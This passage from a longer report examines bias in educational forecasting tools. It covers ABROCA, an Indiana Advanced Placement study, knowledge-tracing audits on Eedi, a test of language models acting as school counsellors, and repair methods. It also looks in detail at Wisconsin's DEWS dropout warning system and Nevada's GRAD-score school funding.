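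Evidence from universities is indirect, since their students have already finished school, but it supports the same conclusion. The college models in *Inside the Black Box* more often predicted failure for Black and Hispanic students who went on to succeed. Results for minority groups also varied more with how the researchers split the data, so a college would be less sure how well its model works for those students.

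### The area between two curves

A model's error rates depend on the cut-off, so it may look fair at one cut-off and unfair at another. ABROCA compares two groups across all cut-offs. For each group, the auditor plots the share of failing pupils the model correctly flags against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. This plot is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves, so 0 means that the curves are identical.

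Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, explain that it can detect differences that cancel out in the AUC. In this invented example, each curve consists of two straight lines:

| | Caught at a 10% false positive rate | Caught at a 50% false positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 72% | 0.70 |
| Group B | 18% | 90% | 0.70 |

The AUCs are equal, but the ABROCA is 0.11. A school that can accept few false alarms would identify a far larger share of the failing pupils in group A than in group B.

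Chance can make the two groups' ROC curves differ, and because ABROCA counts every difference as positive, these differences never cancel out. Borchers and Baker simulated a model that was equally good for two groups of equal size, with an AUC of 0.8 for both. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test pupils, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. An auditor with 100 test pupils could therefore report an ABROCA of 0.08 as bias when there was none.

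Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes a test of whether an observed ABROCA could be due to chance. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the pupils many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a larger value. The test limits false positives but misses a lot of real bias. With 1,000 test pupils, it reliably detected only AUC differences of 0.1 or more. When one group made up 10% of the pupils, even 2,000 pupils were too few to detect a difference of that size reliably.

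ABROCA also can't detect some errors, however large the sample. Like the AUC, it depends only on how a model ranks pupils within each group, so it would not change if every poor child's forecast were 20 percentage points too low. An audit therefore needs to check calibration in each group as well.

### Advanced Placement statistics in Indiana

In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) tried to make forecasts that were early, accurate and fair. They studied 215 pupils who took Advanced Placement statistics at seven Indiana high schools in 2019-20. These courses let pupils earn college credit through an exam marked from 1 to 5. Colleges typically require at least a 3, so the researchers counted pupils who scored below 3 as at risk.

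They made forecasts at three stages. The earliest forecasts used only sex, race, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, previous mathematics classes and the grade each pupil expected. The next added records from an online assignment that ended around 20 November, such as how many questions pupils tried, when they started, how quickly they answered and how well they did. The last added records from a second assignment, in December. At each stage, the researchers fitted four kinds of model and tested them on a quarter of the pupils. The table gives the average results from their analysis by race, before any corrections.

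| Information used | Correct forecasts | At-risk pupils caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 64% | 38% | 44% |
| Background and first assignment | 65% | 32% | 46% |
| Background and both assignments | 67% | 42% | 50% |

These figures imply that about 18 of roughly 54 test pupils were at risk. Forecasting that no pupil was at risk would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, which matches the best accuracy in the table. After the first assignment, the models identified on average fewer than six of these 18 pupils.

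Cheng and colleagues recommend making the forecast after the first assignment, because the gaps between White or Asian pupils and everyone else were smallest then and forecast performance did not differ significantly between stages. They measured gaps in the share of pupils flagged, the share of at-risk pupils caught and the share of flags that were correct, as well as an average of two error-rate differences. All four were below 0.20, the limit they had set.

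The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 25 of the 215 pupils were neither White nor Asian, so about six of them were in the test set. If a third of those six, or two pupils, were at risk, correctly identifying one more or one fewer would change the share of at-risk pupils identified in that group by 50 percentage points.

The separate analysis by sex also shows how unstable the results are. It seems to have used the same pupils and features, but after the first assignment the models identified 68% of at-risk pupils instead of 32%, most likely because the test set contained different pupils.

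The researchers then tried to reduce the gaps between racial groups, first by copying the records of under-represented pupils until the groups were equal in size. All the performance measures rose, but the gap in flag rates widened at every stage. The improvement may not be real, because the order of steps in the article suggests that they copied the records before splitting the data.

Next they chose the cut-offs to reduce the differences between groups. This narrowed the gap in flag rates at every stage. After the first assignment, it also reduced the gap in the share of at-risk pupils who were flagged to about 0.10. Accuracy fell slightly at the first two stages. The gap in how often flags were correct grew, but the increase was not statistically significant.

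Removing race from the repaired models made little difference to accuracy, and after the first assignment it did not significantly change any of the gaps. In the other analysis, removing sex made the models less accurate and widened the gaps until the researchers adjusted the cut-offs. All the significance tests compare the scores of four models on very few pupils, so they show whether the four methods agreed but give little indication of what would happen with another class.

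### Forecasting the next answer

Online exercise platforms can test for bias on far more data. Many use knowledge tracing, in which a model forecasts whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. The software can then choose the pupil's next exercise or move her on from a skill she has practised enough.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, audited four such models on 15.9 million answers from 118,971 pupils on Eedi, a mathematics platform. All four were worse at forecasting the answers of pupils eligible for free school meals or related funding. The AUC for these pupils was 0.018 to 0.023 lower, and the ABROCA was in the same range. None of 200 random shuffles of the group labels gave an ABROCA as large, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between boys and girls was negligible.

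The average gap for poorer pupils is small, but the gap is larger in some mathematical topics. The largest ABROCA across 195 topics was 0.122. At most 39 topics showed a statistically significant difference, and that count is probably too high because the test treated answers from the same pupil as independent.

The most accurate model had the largest gap. Unlike the other three, it learned the difficulty of each question, which raised its overall AUC to 0.807, compared with 0.757 to 0.765 for the others. When Dang and colleagues removed that component, both the extra accuracy and the extra gap disappeared. The model almost certainly improved forecasts for poorer pupils too, though by less than for other pupils, because overall AUC rose by about 0.04 while the gap grew by only 0.005.

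The cause of the gap is uncertain. Poorer pupils had shorter records, with an average of 148 forecasts each against 180 for the others, so the models had less information about them. The audit also leaves out the 71% of pupils who had no record of whether they were eligible.

Dang and colleagues also tested the models on adult students at Britain's Open University, which is only indirect evidence about schools. There the gap was between men and women. It was statistically significant when the pass mark for a correct answer was 40 or 70, but not when it was 60.

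### Language models as school counsellors

Comparing a model's errors across groups can't show whether it treats two pupils differently because of their background, since real pupils differ in many ways at once. A researcher can test a language model for this by changing one word in a pupil's written description and keeping the rest the same.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Google. They wrote 900 short descriptions of pupils and paired each with 15 labels for the pupil, such as "low-income", "affluent" or just "a student". Each model had to act as an experienced school counsellor and choose one of four answers, scored from 1 to 4. The models gave 243,000 answers in total.

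Social class had the most consistent effect. When the models were given only the label, their career forecasts were 0.59 points lower for a low-income pupil than for "a student", and 0.39 points higher for an affluent pupil. The effects of race were more mixed: the models gave more optimistic college forecasts for African American girls than for the unlabelled student, but were less likely to identify Hispanic boys as gifted.

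The gaps were smaller when the models were given concrete figures such as marks and attendance. The average difference from the unlabelled student, in either direction, was 0.07 points with such figures and 0.19 with vague descriptions. Schools have these figures, so the results with only a label probably overstate the bias in schools' use of the models. Those results may be closer to what happens when a teenager types a short question into a chatbot.

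GPT-5.2 showed the least bias and Grok 4.1 Fast the strongest bias by social class, while DeepSeek Reasoner stayed biased even when it had concrete figures. A school therefore can't assume that an audit of one model applies to another.

This experiment measured differences in treatment rather than errors, because the pupils were invented and had no real results to compare with the forecasts. Low-income pupils have worse outcomes on average, so a lower forecast based only on that label might be accurate, but it would still be a bad reason to advise a particular child against university.

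### What the repairs change

*Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* divides repairs by whether they change the training data, the training process or the finished forecasts.

Reweighting adjusts how much each past pupil counts during training. A pupil in group g with outcome y gets the weight

weight = (share of pupils in g × share of pupils with y) / share of pupils in g with y

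In the invented district from earlier, 290 of the 1,000 pupils on free meals do not graduate on time, compared with 60 of the 1,000 other pupils. Each poor pupil who does not graduate on time gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.175 / 0.145, or about 0.60, and each better-off pupil who does not gets about 2.92. After weighting, 17.5% of each group in the training data do not graduate on time. This reduces any tendency of the model to treat poverty itself as a sign of failure. But if the original difference was real, it also makes the model underestimate poor pupils' risk.

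Adversarial training, which Coston tried on law-school data, trains the model so that a second network can't recover the pupil's group from the model's internal data. Dang and colleagues tried both adversarial training and reweighting on the knowledge-tracing models, and neither reduced the gap for poorer pupils on Eedi. The second network identified pupils' groups no better than chance, so adversarial training had apparently worked as designed. But neither method gives the model more information about a pupil's mathematics.

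In the Open University data, adversarial training nearly eliminated one model's gap between men and women, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The training also made the model much worse for everyone, lowering its overall AUC from 0.839 to 0.711.

Separate cut-offs change which pupils are flagged without changing the forecasts. If a tool misses more struggling pupils in one group, the school can flag pupils in that group at a lower level of risk. This identifies more of the pupils who are struggling but also raises more false alarms in that group. The school also has to know each child's group when it uses the tool, and two children with the same forecast may be treated differently. Still, the method directly addresses the error that matters for early help, which is missing pupils who are struggling, and in the Indiana study it narrowed the intended gaps.

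In *Unbias me! Mitigating Algorithmic Bias for Less-studied Demographic Groups*, Rzepka, Fernsel and colleagues (2023) reduced most of the biases they found in language-learning software, but the best method differed from group to group, and some methods made the forecasts fairer for one group but less fair for others. In *Inside the Black Box*, a college study that used data on 15,244 students, no single method removed all the disparities, according to AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*.

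### The price of equal forecasts

Some repairs aim to give two groups the same average forecast. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculated the least this can cost in accuracy. If the model can't use the group itself as a feature, the smallest possible increase in its average squared error is

p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the pupils, Δ is the difference between their average forecasts from the best possible model, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain.

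In the earlier example of the two postcodes, half of the children were poor, and a model that used only the postcode forecast a 66% chance of graduating on time in the north and 84% in the south. The average forecasts for poor and better-off children differed by 0.108, and postcode explained 36% of the variation in poverty. Removing that gap therefore raises the mean squared error by at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.108² / 0.36, or 0.0081. This equals the entire variance of the forecasts, so the only way to remove the gap is to forecast 75% for every child, which would not help the school decide which children need support.

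Making forecasts fairer between groups can greatly reduce their accuracy, even when a pupil's group is hard to predict from the features. The loss depends on whether the information that separates the groups also predicts results. In the real data that Hounzinhin and colleagues studied, the same information largely did both, because the groups differed in how much they already knew.

In the Eedi data, disadvantaged pupils answered correctly 8.2 percentage points less often than other pupils, and a knowledge-tracing model without data on disadvantage forecast a gap of 4.8 points. Removing information about disadvantage from the model's internal data still left 61% of the forecast gap, partly because the model also used the next skill as an input, and the two groups tended to practise different skills. Correcting the forecasts directly left only about 3% of the gap but lowered the AUC from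 0.72 to 0.64.

The added errors all shift a group's forecasts in the same direction. The model now overestimates disadvantaged pupils on average, so the software may give them less help, set exercises that are too hard and end their practice too soon. In simulated lessons, the researchers required the program that gives out help to keep the forecast gap in an artificial disparity score at zero. This widened the knowledge gap between the groups in all 28 settings tested. It also lowered one group's knowledge in 23 of the 24 settings where group membership affected learning.

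This is a strong argument against equalising forecasts when the target is trustworthy, as a pupil's answer to a mathematics question roughly is. It is weaker for a teacher's mark, because correcting for a prejudiced mark would also count as a loss in the formula.

### Groups too small to test

Researchers have audited some groups much more than others. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, list race among the most studied categories. Pan and Zhang, in *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, note that dropout forecasts for secondary schools have been studied less. None of the audits of Indiana, Eedi or the language models compared pupils by disability or home language, although the high-school dropout study found problems with both.

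Some differences in error go undetected because the data are missing. An auditor can't compare disabled pupils with others if the platform never recorded who was disabled. Differences can also be hidden when researchers merge small groups to get usable numbers. In the Indiana study, all pupils who were neither White nor Asian, including Black and Hispanic pupils, formed a single group, so a model could underestimate the performance of some and overestimate that of others without any gap appearing in the results.

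Error rates are even harder to measure for groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as disabled girls from poor families. Suppose a tool misses 40% of the struggling pupils in such a group. To estimate this figure to within ten percentage points, an auditor needs about 92 struggling pupils from the group. If a fifth of the group's members struggle and the group makes up 1% of all pupils, the test set must contain about 46,000 children.

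Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Five ethnic groups, split by sex, income, disability and home language into two categories each, make 80 groups. If an auditor compares each group with all other pupils and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, about four groups will appear to face bias even if the model is fair to all of them. Dang and colleagues corrected for this across their 44 main tests, but such corrections also make real differences harder to detect. Schools can combine several year groups to get more pupils, if the model and the way staff record the data have not changed much. A statewide system such as Wisconsin's has far more pupils than seven high schools do.

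## Wisconsin's dropout forecasts, 2012 to 2023

For about ten years Wisconsin used a model called the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to forecast how likely its sixth- to ninth-graders were to graduate from high school on time. It is one of the most fully publicly documented school forecasting systems, because researchers have compared its forecasts with the results of about 215,000 pupils and journalists have interviewed pupils and school staff about it.

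### Building the model

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that in 2011 the state's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. The governor, Scott Walker, refused the grants and cut state funding for schools by nearly $800 million, about 7%, over two years. The department instead started piloting DEWS in 2012, hoping that early forecasts would help close the gaps between racial groups. Those gaps were still wide in 2022, when 94% of White pupils graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black pupils.

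Jared Knowles, who designed the model, described it in *Of Needles and Haystacks* (2015). By then it covered over 225,000 pupils and used only data that schools already had to report. Its features included race, sex, family income, disability, skill in English, whether the pupil had repeated a grade, and whether any disciplinary incident involved drugs, a weapon or an assault. The model also used data about a pupil's classmates, such as their average test scores and how many were non-White or had been suspended. Two pupils with otherwise identical records could therefore get different forecasts because of their race or their school.

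The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told schools little about this. Its 2015 fact sheet, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, lists attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results as the data DEWS uses, and compares the forecast to a car's "check engine" light. A later department guide, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, mentions "a combination of student demographic attributes" without naming race or income.

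The dashboards also rated each pupil separately on attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results. A pupil who missed more than 20 days in a year, for instance, was rated high-risk for attendance. Staff could act on these ratings, but the ratings covered only some of the inputs to the overall score. A pupil could in principle be labelled red overall, partly because of her race and school, without a red rating in any of the four areas.

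The forecasts for eighth-graders in 2020-21 also relied on old data, the students' sixth-grade test scores, because the pandemic cancelled the state tests in spring 2020.

Knowles was willing to accept 25 false alarms for each future dropout the model identified. In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), The Markup's reporter explains that the state deliberately tolerated many false alarms to miss fewer dropouts. However, 25 to 1 can't have been the target for the system as a whole, because about nine in ten Wisconsin pupils graduate on time. Even flagging every child would produce only about nine false alarms for each non-graduate.

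The ratio makes more sense as a judgement that missing one dropout is as bad as raising 25 false alarms. A school that agreed would flag any pupil with more than a 1 in 26 chance (about 4%) of not graduating on time. DEWS applied the high-risk label only at a much higher risk, about 25%. With the usual margin of 0.03, the label began at a forecast 0.755 chance of graduating on time.

### How well it forecast

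Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade forecasts for four cohorts. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. The table applies these rates to 1,000 typical pupils, using 69% for the high-risk group.

| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | 110 | 76 | 34 |
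| Moderate risk (yellow) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk (green) | 830 | 805 | 25 |

Pupils labelled red were about ten times as likely as those labelled green not to graduate on time. But most red pupils did graduate on time, and more than a third of all pupils who did not had been labelled green. According to the 2015 fact sheet, DEWS would identify "over 6 in 10" of the pupils who later dropped out or graduated late. On these figures, the red label alone identified only about half, and DEWS reached the stated share only if yellow labels are counted too.

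The Markup's headline finding was that DEWS is wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicts that a pupil won't graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar figure for the red label, but "wrong" is misleading. DEWS gave each pupil a probability, and a red label could mean a 74% chance of graduating, as it did for Ruth, the invented eighth-grader. Her forecast would not be wrong if she graduated. The problem is that a teacher who sees only that her risk is "high" may think she probably won't graduate on time.

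The scores ranked pupils with an AUC of 0.80, whereas Knowles had estimated 0.86. Perdomo and colleagues also fitted a new model to the same features and tested it on a random fifth of the pupils, where it reached 0.86. This test was easier because the new model was trained on other pupils in the same year groups, while DEWS was trained on children several years older. The difficulty of forecasting for future pupils therefore probably explains much of the drop from 0.86 to 0.80, though effective help for flagged pupils could also have lowered the AUC.

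Even the new model left most of the variation in graduation unexplained, with an R² of 0.18. Its yes-or-no predictions of graduation were wrong for 6.6% of pupils, compared with 7% if every pupil had been predicted to graduate.

### Two findings about race

The scores also underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. The error was small near the cut-off, where 83% of pupils with forecasts of roughly 0.76 to 0.81 graduated, but much larger at lower scores, and larger for White pupils than for others.

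Perdomo and colleagues compared White and non-White pupils who had the same actual chance of graduating. Where that chance was 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would reach the White pupils sooner, although both groups needed help equally. The same was true at other levels of risk. Poorer pupils and disabled pupils were at a similar disadvantage.

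Since race was one of its features, the model could in principle have corrected for this. But according to Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction software notes, the program shortlisted models partly by their AUC divided by the square root of their running time. AUC does not measure calibration, so this method could favour a model whose forecasts for one group were far too low.

The state's own 2021 analysis, obtained by The Markup, seems to show the opposite bias. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* reports that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils, than for White pupils. So DEWS appears to have raised too many alarms about Black pupils while also underestimating their need for help compared with White pupils.

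Both can be true if "false alarm rate" means the false positive rate, the share of future graduates who got a flag. The Markup describes the false discovery rate, the share of flags that turned out to be wrong. There are two reasons to doubt that the state measured this.

In the calibration data, non-White pupils graduated less often than White pupils with the same score. Flags on non-White pupils should therefore have been wrong less often than flags on White pupils, unless the flagged White pupils had much lower scores.

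The other is arithmetic. About 71% of Black pupils graduate on time, and those the model flags should not graduate more often than that, unless it ranks Black pupils worse than chance would. Their false discovery rate should therefore be at most 71%. If the 42- and 18-point gaps were gaps in false discovery rates, the White rate would be at most 29%, and the Hispanic rate, 18 points higher, at most 47%. But The Markup reports an overall rate of nearly 75%, which is higher than all three.

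The next table shows how the two findings can both be true. The graduation rates are Wisconsin's, but the numbers of flags are invented to produce a 42-point gap.

| | 1,000 White pupils | 1,000 Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Will graduate on time | 940 | 710 |
| Will not graduate on time | 60 | 290 |
| Flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Flagged, but will graduate | 38 | 327 |
| False discovery rate | 76% | 65% |
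| False positive rate | 4% | 46% |

In this example, a flag is more likely to be correct for a Black pupil than for a White pupil, which fits the calibration data. But among pupils who will graduate, Black pupils are about eleven times as likely as White pupils to be flagged. Most of that difference comes from the unequal base rates, as the formula linking error rates predicts.

This explanation is an inference, because the state never released the rates behind the two gaps. The state gave Feathers the number of pupils of each race who got each label in every district (*DEWS and CCREWS district data*), but the request did not cover who graduated, so the counts can't show which rate the state calculated. Perdomo and colleagues also combined Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American pupils into one non-White group, and the calibration gap may differ among them.

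If a red label led to tutoring, the calibration gap did more harm than the false positive gap, because a Black pupil generally had to be at greater risk than a White pupil to get the same help. The false positive gap did more harm if the label mainly lowered teachers' expectations.

The state could not easily have fixed both gaps. Correcting the scores separately for each group would have removed the calibration gap. But if the state had still labelled 11% of pupils as high risk, the correction would have moved some of those labels from White to non-White pupils and widened the gap in false positive rates.

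### Testing the red label

Accurate forecasts are useful only if schools act on them and the help works. Comparing pupils labelled red with those labelled green can't test this, because the red group was already less likely to graduate. Researchers have tested some other early warning systems in randomised trials, but those studying Wisconsin's had to find a fair comparison in existing records.

They used a regression discontinuity, which compares pupils just on either side of a cut-off, in this case 0.785. With the usual margin added, a pupil with a forecast of 0.75 scores 0.78 and gets a red label, while a pupil with a forecast of 0.76 scores 0.79 and gets a yellow one. These two pupils are almost equally likely to graduate, so if those just below the cut-off graduate noticeably more often than those just above it, the label is probably the reason.

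Perdomo and colleagues first selected pupils whose forecast plus margin was within 0.01 of the cut-off, which left 1,888 pupils. Ruth, at 0.77, would be just outside the range. The researchers included only districts that had logged in to the state's website at least once a year, because forecasts can't have any effect if nobody opens them.

They then fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off. If u is a pupil's forecast plus the margin, and D is 1 for a red label and 0 for a yellow one, the equation is

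chance of graduating = a + τD + b(u − 0.785) + cD(u − 0.785)

Pupils with higher scores graduate more often, so the terms with b and c account for this trend and let its slope differ on the two sides of the cut-off. The remaining jump at the cut-off, τ, is the estimated effect of getting a red label instead of a yellow one.

The method fails if someone can move particular pupils across the line, for example if staff alter records to get a favourite pupil extra help. The researchers looked for an unusual cluster of pupils just to one side of the line and found none. Pupils on the two sides also had similar attendance, family income and ethnicity.

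The estimated effect was a 4.8-percentage-point increase in on-time graduation (95% interval −2 to 12). That would be a large benefit, roughly equal to the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harm. For a yellow label instead of a green one, the estimate was 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

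The study was too small to reliably detect an effect of less than about ten points, and an effect that large would be remarkable for a coloured label. The estimate also depends on which pupils count as close to the cut-off. It was 5.7 points when the researchers halved the range and 2.4 when they doubled it. They describe their conclusions as largely insensitive to this choice, which is true of the uncertainty but less true of the size of the effect.

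Estimates were lower for some of the pupils the state most wanted to help, at 1.8 points for non-White pupils and 2.8 for pupils who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Both intervals are wide and include zero, so they don't show that these pupils gained less than others.

The method also measures only the effect of changing the label for pupils near the cut-off. Staff could see the scores, and the department let schools choose their own cut-offs. A counsellor who relied on the scores and ignored the colours would treat pupils at 0.78 and 0.79 alike, so any benefit from her work would not appear as a jump at the cut-off. The result provides little evidence about pupils with very low scores, who may have gained more from attention or may already have been getting it.

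Perdomo and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the cut-off. The state refitted its models every year, so similar pupils in different years could get somewhat different forecasts. If the forecasts affected graduation, a pupil's forecast should help predict whether she graduated, even after accounting for all her other data. Adding the DEWS score and label to a new model raised its AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. This is weak evidence that the forecasts had no effect, because they may have varied too little between years and because a modest benefit for a tenth of pupils would barely change the AUC.

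The wording of the conclusion has changed. The abstract of the first version, from April 2023, states that there was "no evidence that it has led to improved graduation rates". The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported the same month that DEWS had not affected graduation for high-risk pupils. In the version published at a conference in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues write that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but that they cannot reliably rule out that it had no benefit. The later wording is more accurate, because an interval that reaches 12 points is poor evidence that the label has no effect.

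### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Even if the help works, a state may be able to decide where to send it without a forecast for each child. Perdomo and colleagues argue that information on schools and districts would do about as well.

The researchers fitted two models to the records of about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the data, including each pupil's race, attendance and test scores. The other used only data about the pupil's surroundings, such as classmates' average scores, income in the district and spending per pupil. For each model, the researchers then selected the 11% of pupils with the worst forecasts, the same share that DEWS labelled high risk.

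| | Worst 11%, using all data | Worst 11%, using school and district data |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores | 1.1 standard deviations below the mean | 0.7 below the mean |
| Boys | nearly 63% | 52.5% |

Suppose some form of help raises each of these pupils' chances of graduating by five percentage points. Each group contains about 4,400 pupils, so helping either would produce about 220 extra graduates. The model with individual data finds pupils at greater risk, but under this assumption helping them produces no more graduates, because both groups' graduation rates are low enough to rise by five points.

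The argument depends heavily on the five points being the same for both groups. Suppose instead that one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time do so because of the help. Without it, about 1,720 of the pupils chosen with all the data would not graduate on time, compared with about 1,410 of those chosen by school and district. The help would then produce about 215 extra graduates in the first group and 176 in the second, so individual data would add about 40 graduates for every 40,000 pupils. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the effect may differ in the other direction, because pupils chosen by school have better marks and attendance, so they are closer to graduating and may respond better to help.

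The main drawback of choosing by school, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. The individual model gave about 10% of the test pupils less than a 90% chance of graduating, but they were outside the group chosen by school and district. The researchers expect these pupils' schools to have more staff time for them because fewer pupils there are at risk. That may often be true, but the study did not measure it.

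Choosing by school also helps only with deciding where the state should send money or staff. It doesn't help a counsellor who can see twenty pupils decide which twenty, because the school model gives everyone in her school the same forecast. The first version of the paper claimed that, within a school, graduation was essentially independent of a pupil's own performance. If so, the counsellor's choice would hardly matter. The abstract of the published version omits this claim, and the difference between 61% and 68% suggests that individual records do add some information.

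Helping whole schools has clear advantages for the state, though. Nobody has to label a child or collect detailed data on her, and the money can pay for schoolwide improvements such as smaller classes or better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools have graduation rates near 70% and account for 10% of all the pupils who leave school without a diploma. More than 90% of the pupils at these five schools qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, and over two thirds are Black or Hispanic. But the other 90% of pupils who leave without a diploma attend other schools, so the state would need to help pupils elsewhere too.

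### What schools did with the scores

Around two thirds of districts logged in to see their scores at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, according to Perdomo and colleagues. Larger districts and those with lower graduation rates logged in somewhat more often, but the relationships were weak. In The Markup's informal survey, only 38% of the districts that replied used the forecasts. Of more than 400 districts, 80 replied, so the survey may not represent the state. The two figures also measure different things, because a district can download the scores once a year and never act on them.

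The department knew of this problem early. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, cite an unpublished study of how middle-school principals used DEWS, which found that the link between the forecasts and actual help was weaker than it could be. The state could give schools the scores almost for free, but it had no rewards, sanctions or extra money to make schools act on them. Clune and Knowles conclude that such a policy often reaches administrators but goes no further.

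The department published an action guide, which recommended immediate action for high-risk pupils, and ran training sessions around the state. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department gave schools no prescriptive rules for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help pupils received. This makes the regression discontinuity hard to interpret. If the red label had little effect, the help may not have worked, or many pupils may have received none.

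School leaders gave The Markup a less favourable account of the training. Sara Croney, who ran the Maple School District, said the state gave schools the data and told them to "figure it out". Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. DEWS was built to predict on-time graduation, so its accuracy figures do not support using its scores to choose pupils for a programme about violence. Being wrongly chosen for that programme could also harm a child much more than an unnecessary meeting with a counsellor would.

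District staff in Cudahy, a suburb of Milwaukee, first told The Markup that they had not known about the forecasts and that counsellors were excited to have them. After reading the findings on race, the superintendent, Tina Owen-Moore, replied, "That certainly changes my perspective!!"

Pupils objected to the label and the use of race. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a high school in Kenosha, said it made pupils of colour feel "like they automatically have less". Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, said that people who gave her a second chance had helped her.

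Two Black pupils at Cudahy High School, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, wrote about the system in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). Newton argued that the words "high risk" discourage the pupils they are meant to help. Townsend thought the state should use the forecasts to improve schools in high-risk areas, such as the schools she had attended on Milwaukee's north side, rather than to label children. Perdomo and colleagues propose something similar.

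Townsend also described a forecast by her counsellor, who would not recommend her for Advanced Placement classes after her marks fluctuated during a difficult year. Encouraged by Newton and her parents, she enrolled in two anyway and was enjoying them. Nothing in her account suggests that the counsellor had seen a DEWS score, and school staff would still make such judgements without one.

These interviews show how pupils feel about the system but can't measure how much harm it did. None of the pupils Feathers interviewed had heard of DEWS before, so a label could have affected them only through how staff treated them. Feathers told PBS Wisconsin that the risk seemed greatest for new ninth-graders, whose teachers might see the label before getting to know them.

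### The state's defence and the withdrawal

The department rejected the charge of racism. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup, "It's math that reflects our systems." She said the education system itself was systemically racist, and that the department needed tools like DEWS for that reason. She later told PBS Wisconsin that she shared the concern about labels, but that schools had to identify pupils to help them.

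Her defence is partly right. If Black pupils graduate less often because of how schools and society treat them, an accurate forecast will show it, and much of the gap in false positive rates follows from that difference. But the difference does not explain the calibration gap. The scores understated the chances of graduating more for White pupils than for others. That error came from the model, not from Wisconsin's schools, and the state could have corrected it without waiting for society to change.

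The defence also assumes that students got help because they were labelled. In a follow-up that September, The Markup (2023) reported criticism from Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who said that governments must be careful about using race to treat people differently. The Markup argued that preventing dropouts might be a good enough reason to do so, but not if the system didn't prevent any.

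On 12 October 2023, less than six months after The Markup published its investigation, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the DEWS data from its dashboards, along with a similar system for college and career readiness. The notice on its website says that the department is evaluating the future of both systems and tells districts to use their local data in the meantime, but it gives no reason for the removal. The same notice was still there in August 2026.

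## Nevada's use of a risk score to share out school money

Unlike Wisconsin, which gave schools a risk label for each pupil but no money to act on it, Nevada provides about $3,300 a year for most pupils whom a company's software ranks among the 20% least likely to graduate on time. Nevada was the first state to include a machine-learning measure of need in its funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation WestEd for Nevada's Commission on School Funding.

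### From free lunches to a graduation score

Nevada law used to define an at-risk pupil as one eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, unless the State Board of Education chose another measure (Nevada Department of Education, *At-Risk Students*, 2020). Lunch eligibility does little to single out children in need, because whole schools can qualify at once. In 2023/24, 82% of Nevada's pupils were eligible.

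The Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding* gives the newer definition. This definition covers the fifth of pupils most in need of help to graduate and lets the Board choose how to measure need. The state uses the Graduation Related Analytic Data (GRAD) score from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds its pupil records. The company's model compares about 70 facts about a pupil's academic performance, attendance, behaviour, and home and economic stability with the records of earlier cohorts.

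Around 1 October each year, the education department finds the score that cuts off the lowest fifth of pupils statewide and counts the pupils at or below it in each district. For each pupil who qualifies, the district gets an extra 0.35 of the state's base amount the following year. In fiscal 2025 the base was $9,414, so a district received about $3,294 extra per qualifying pupil. It doesn't have to spend the money on that pupil. *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups* (Brown and Tonking, 2026) lists uses that include free pre-kindergarten, summer classes, reading centres and incentives to hire and keep teachers.

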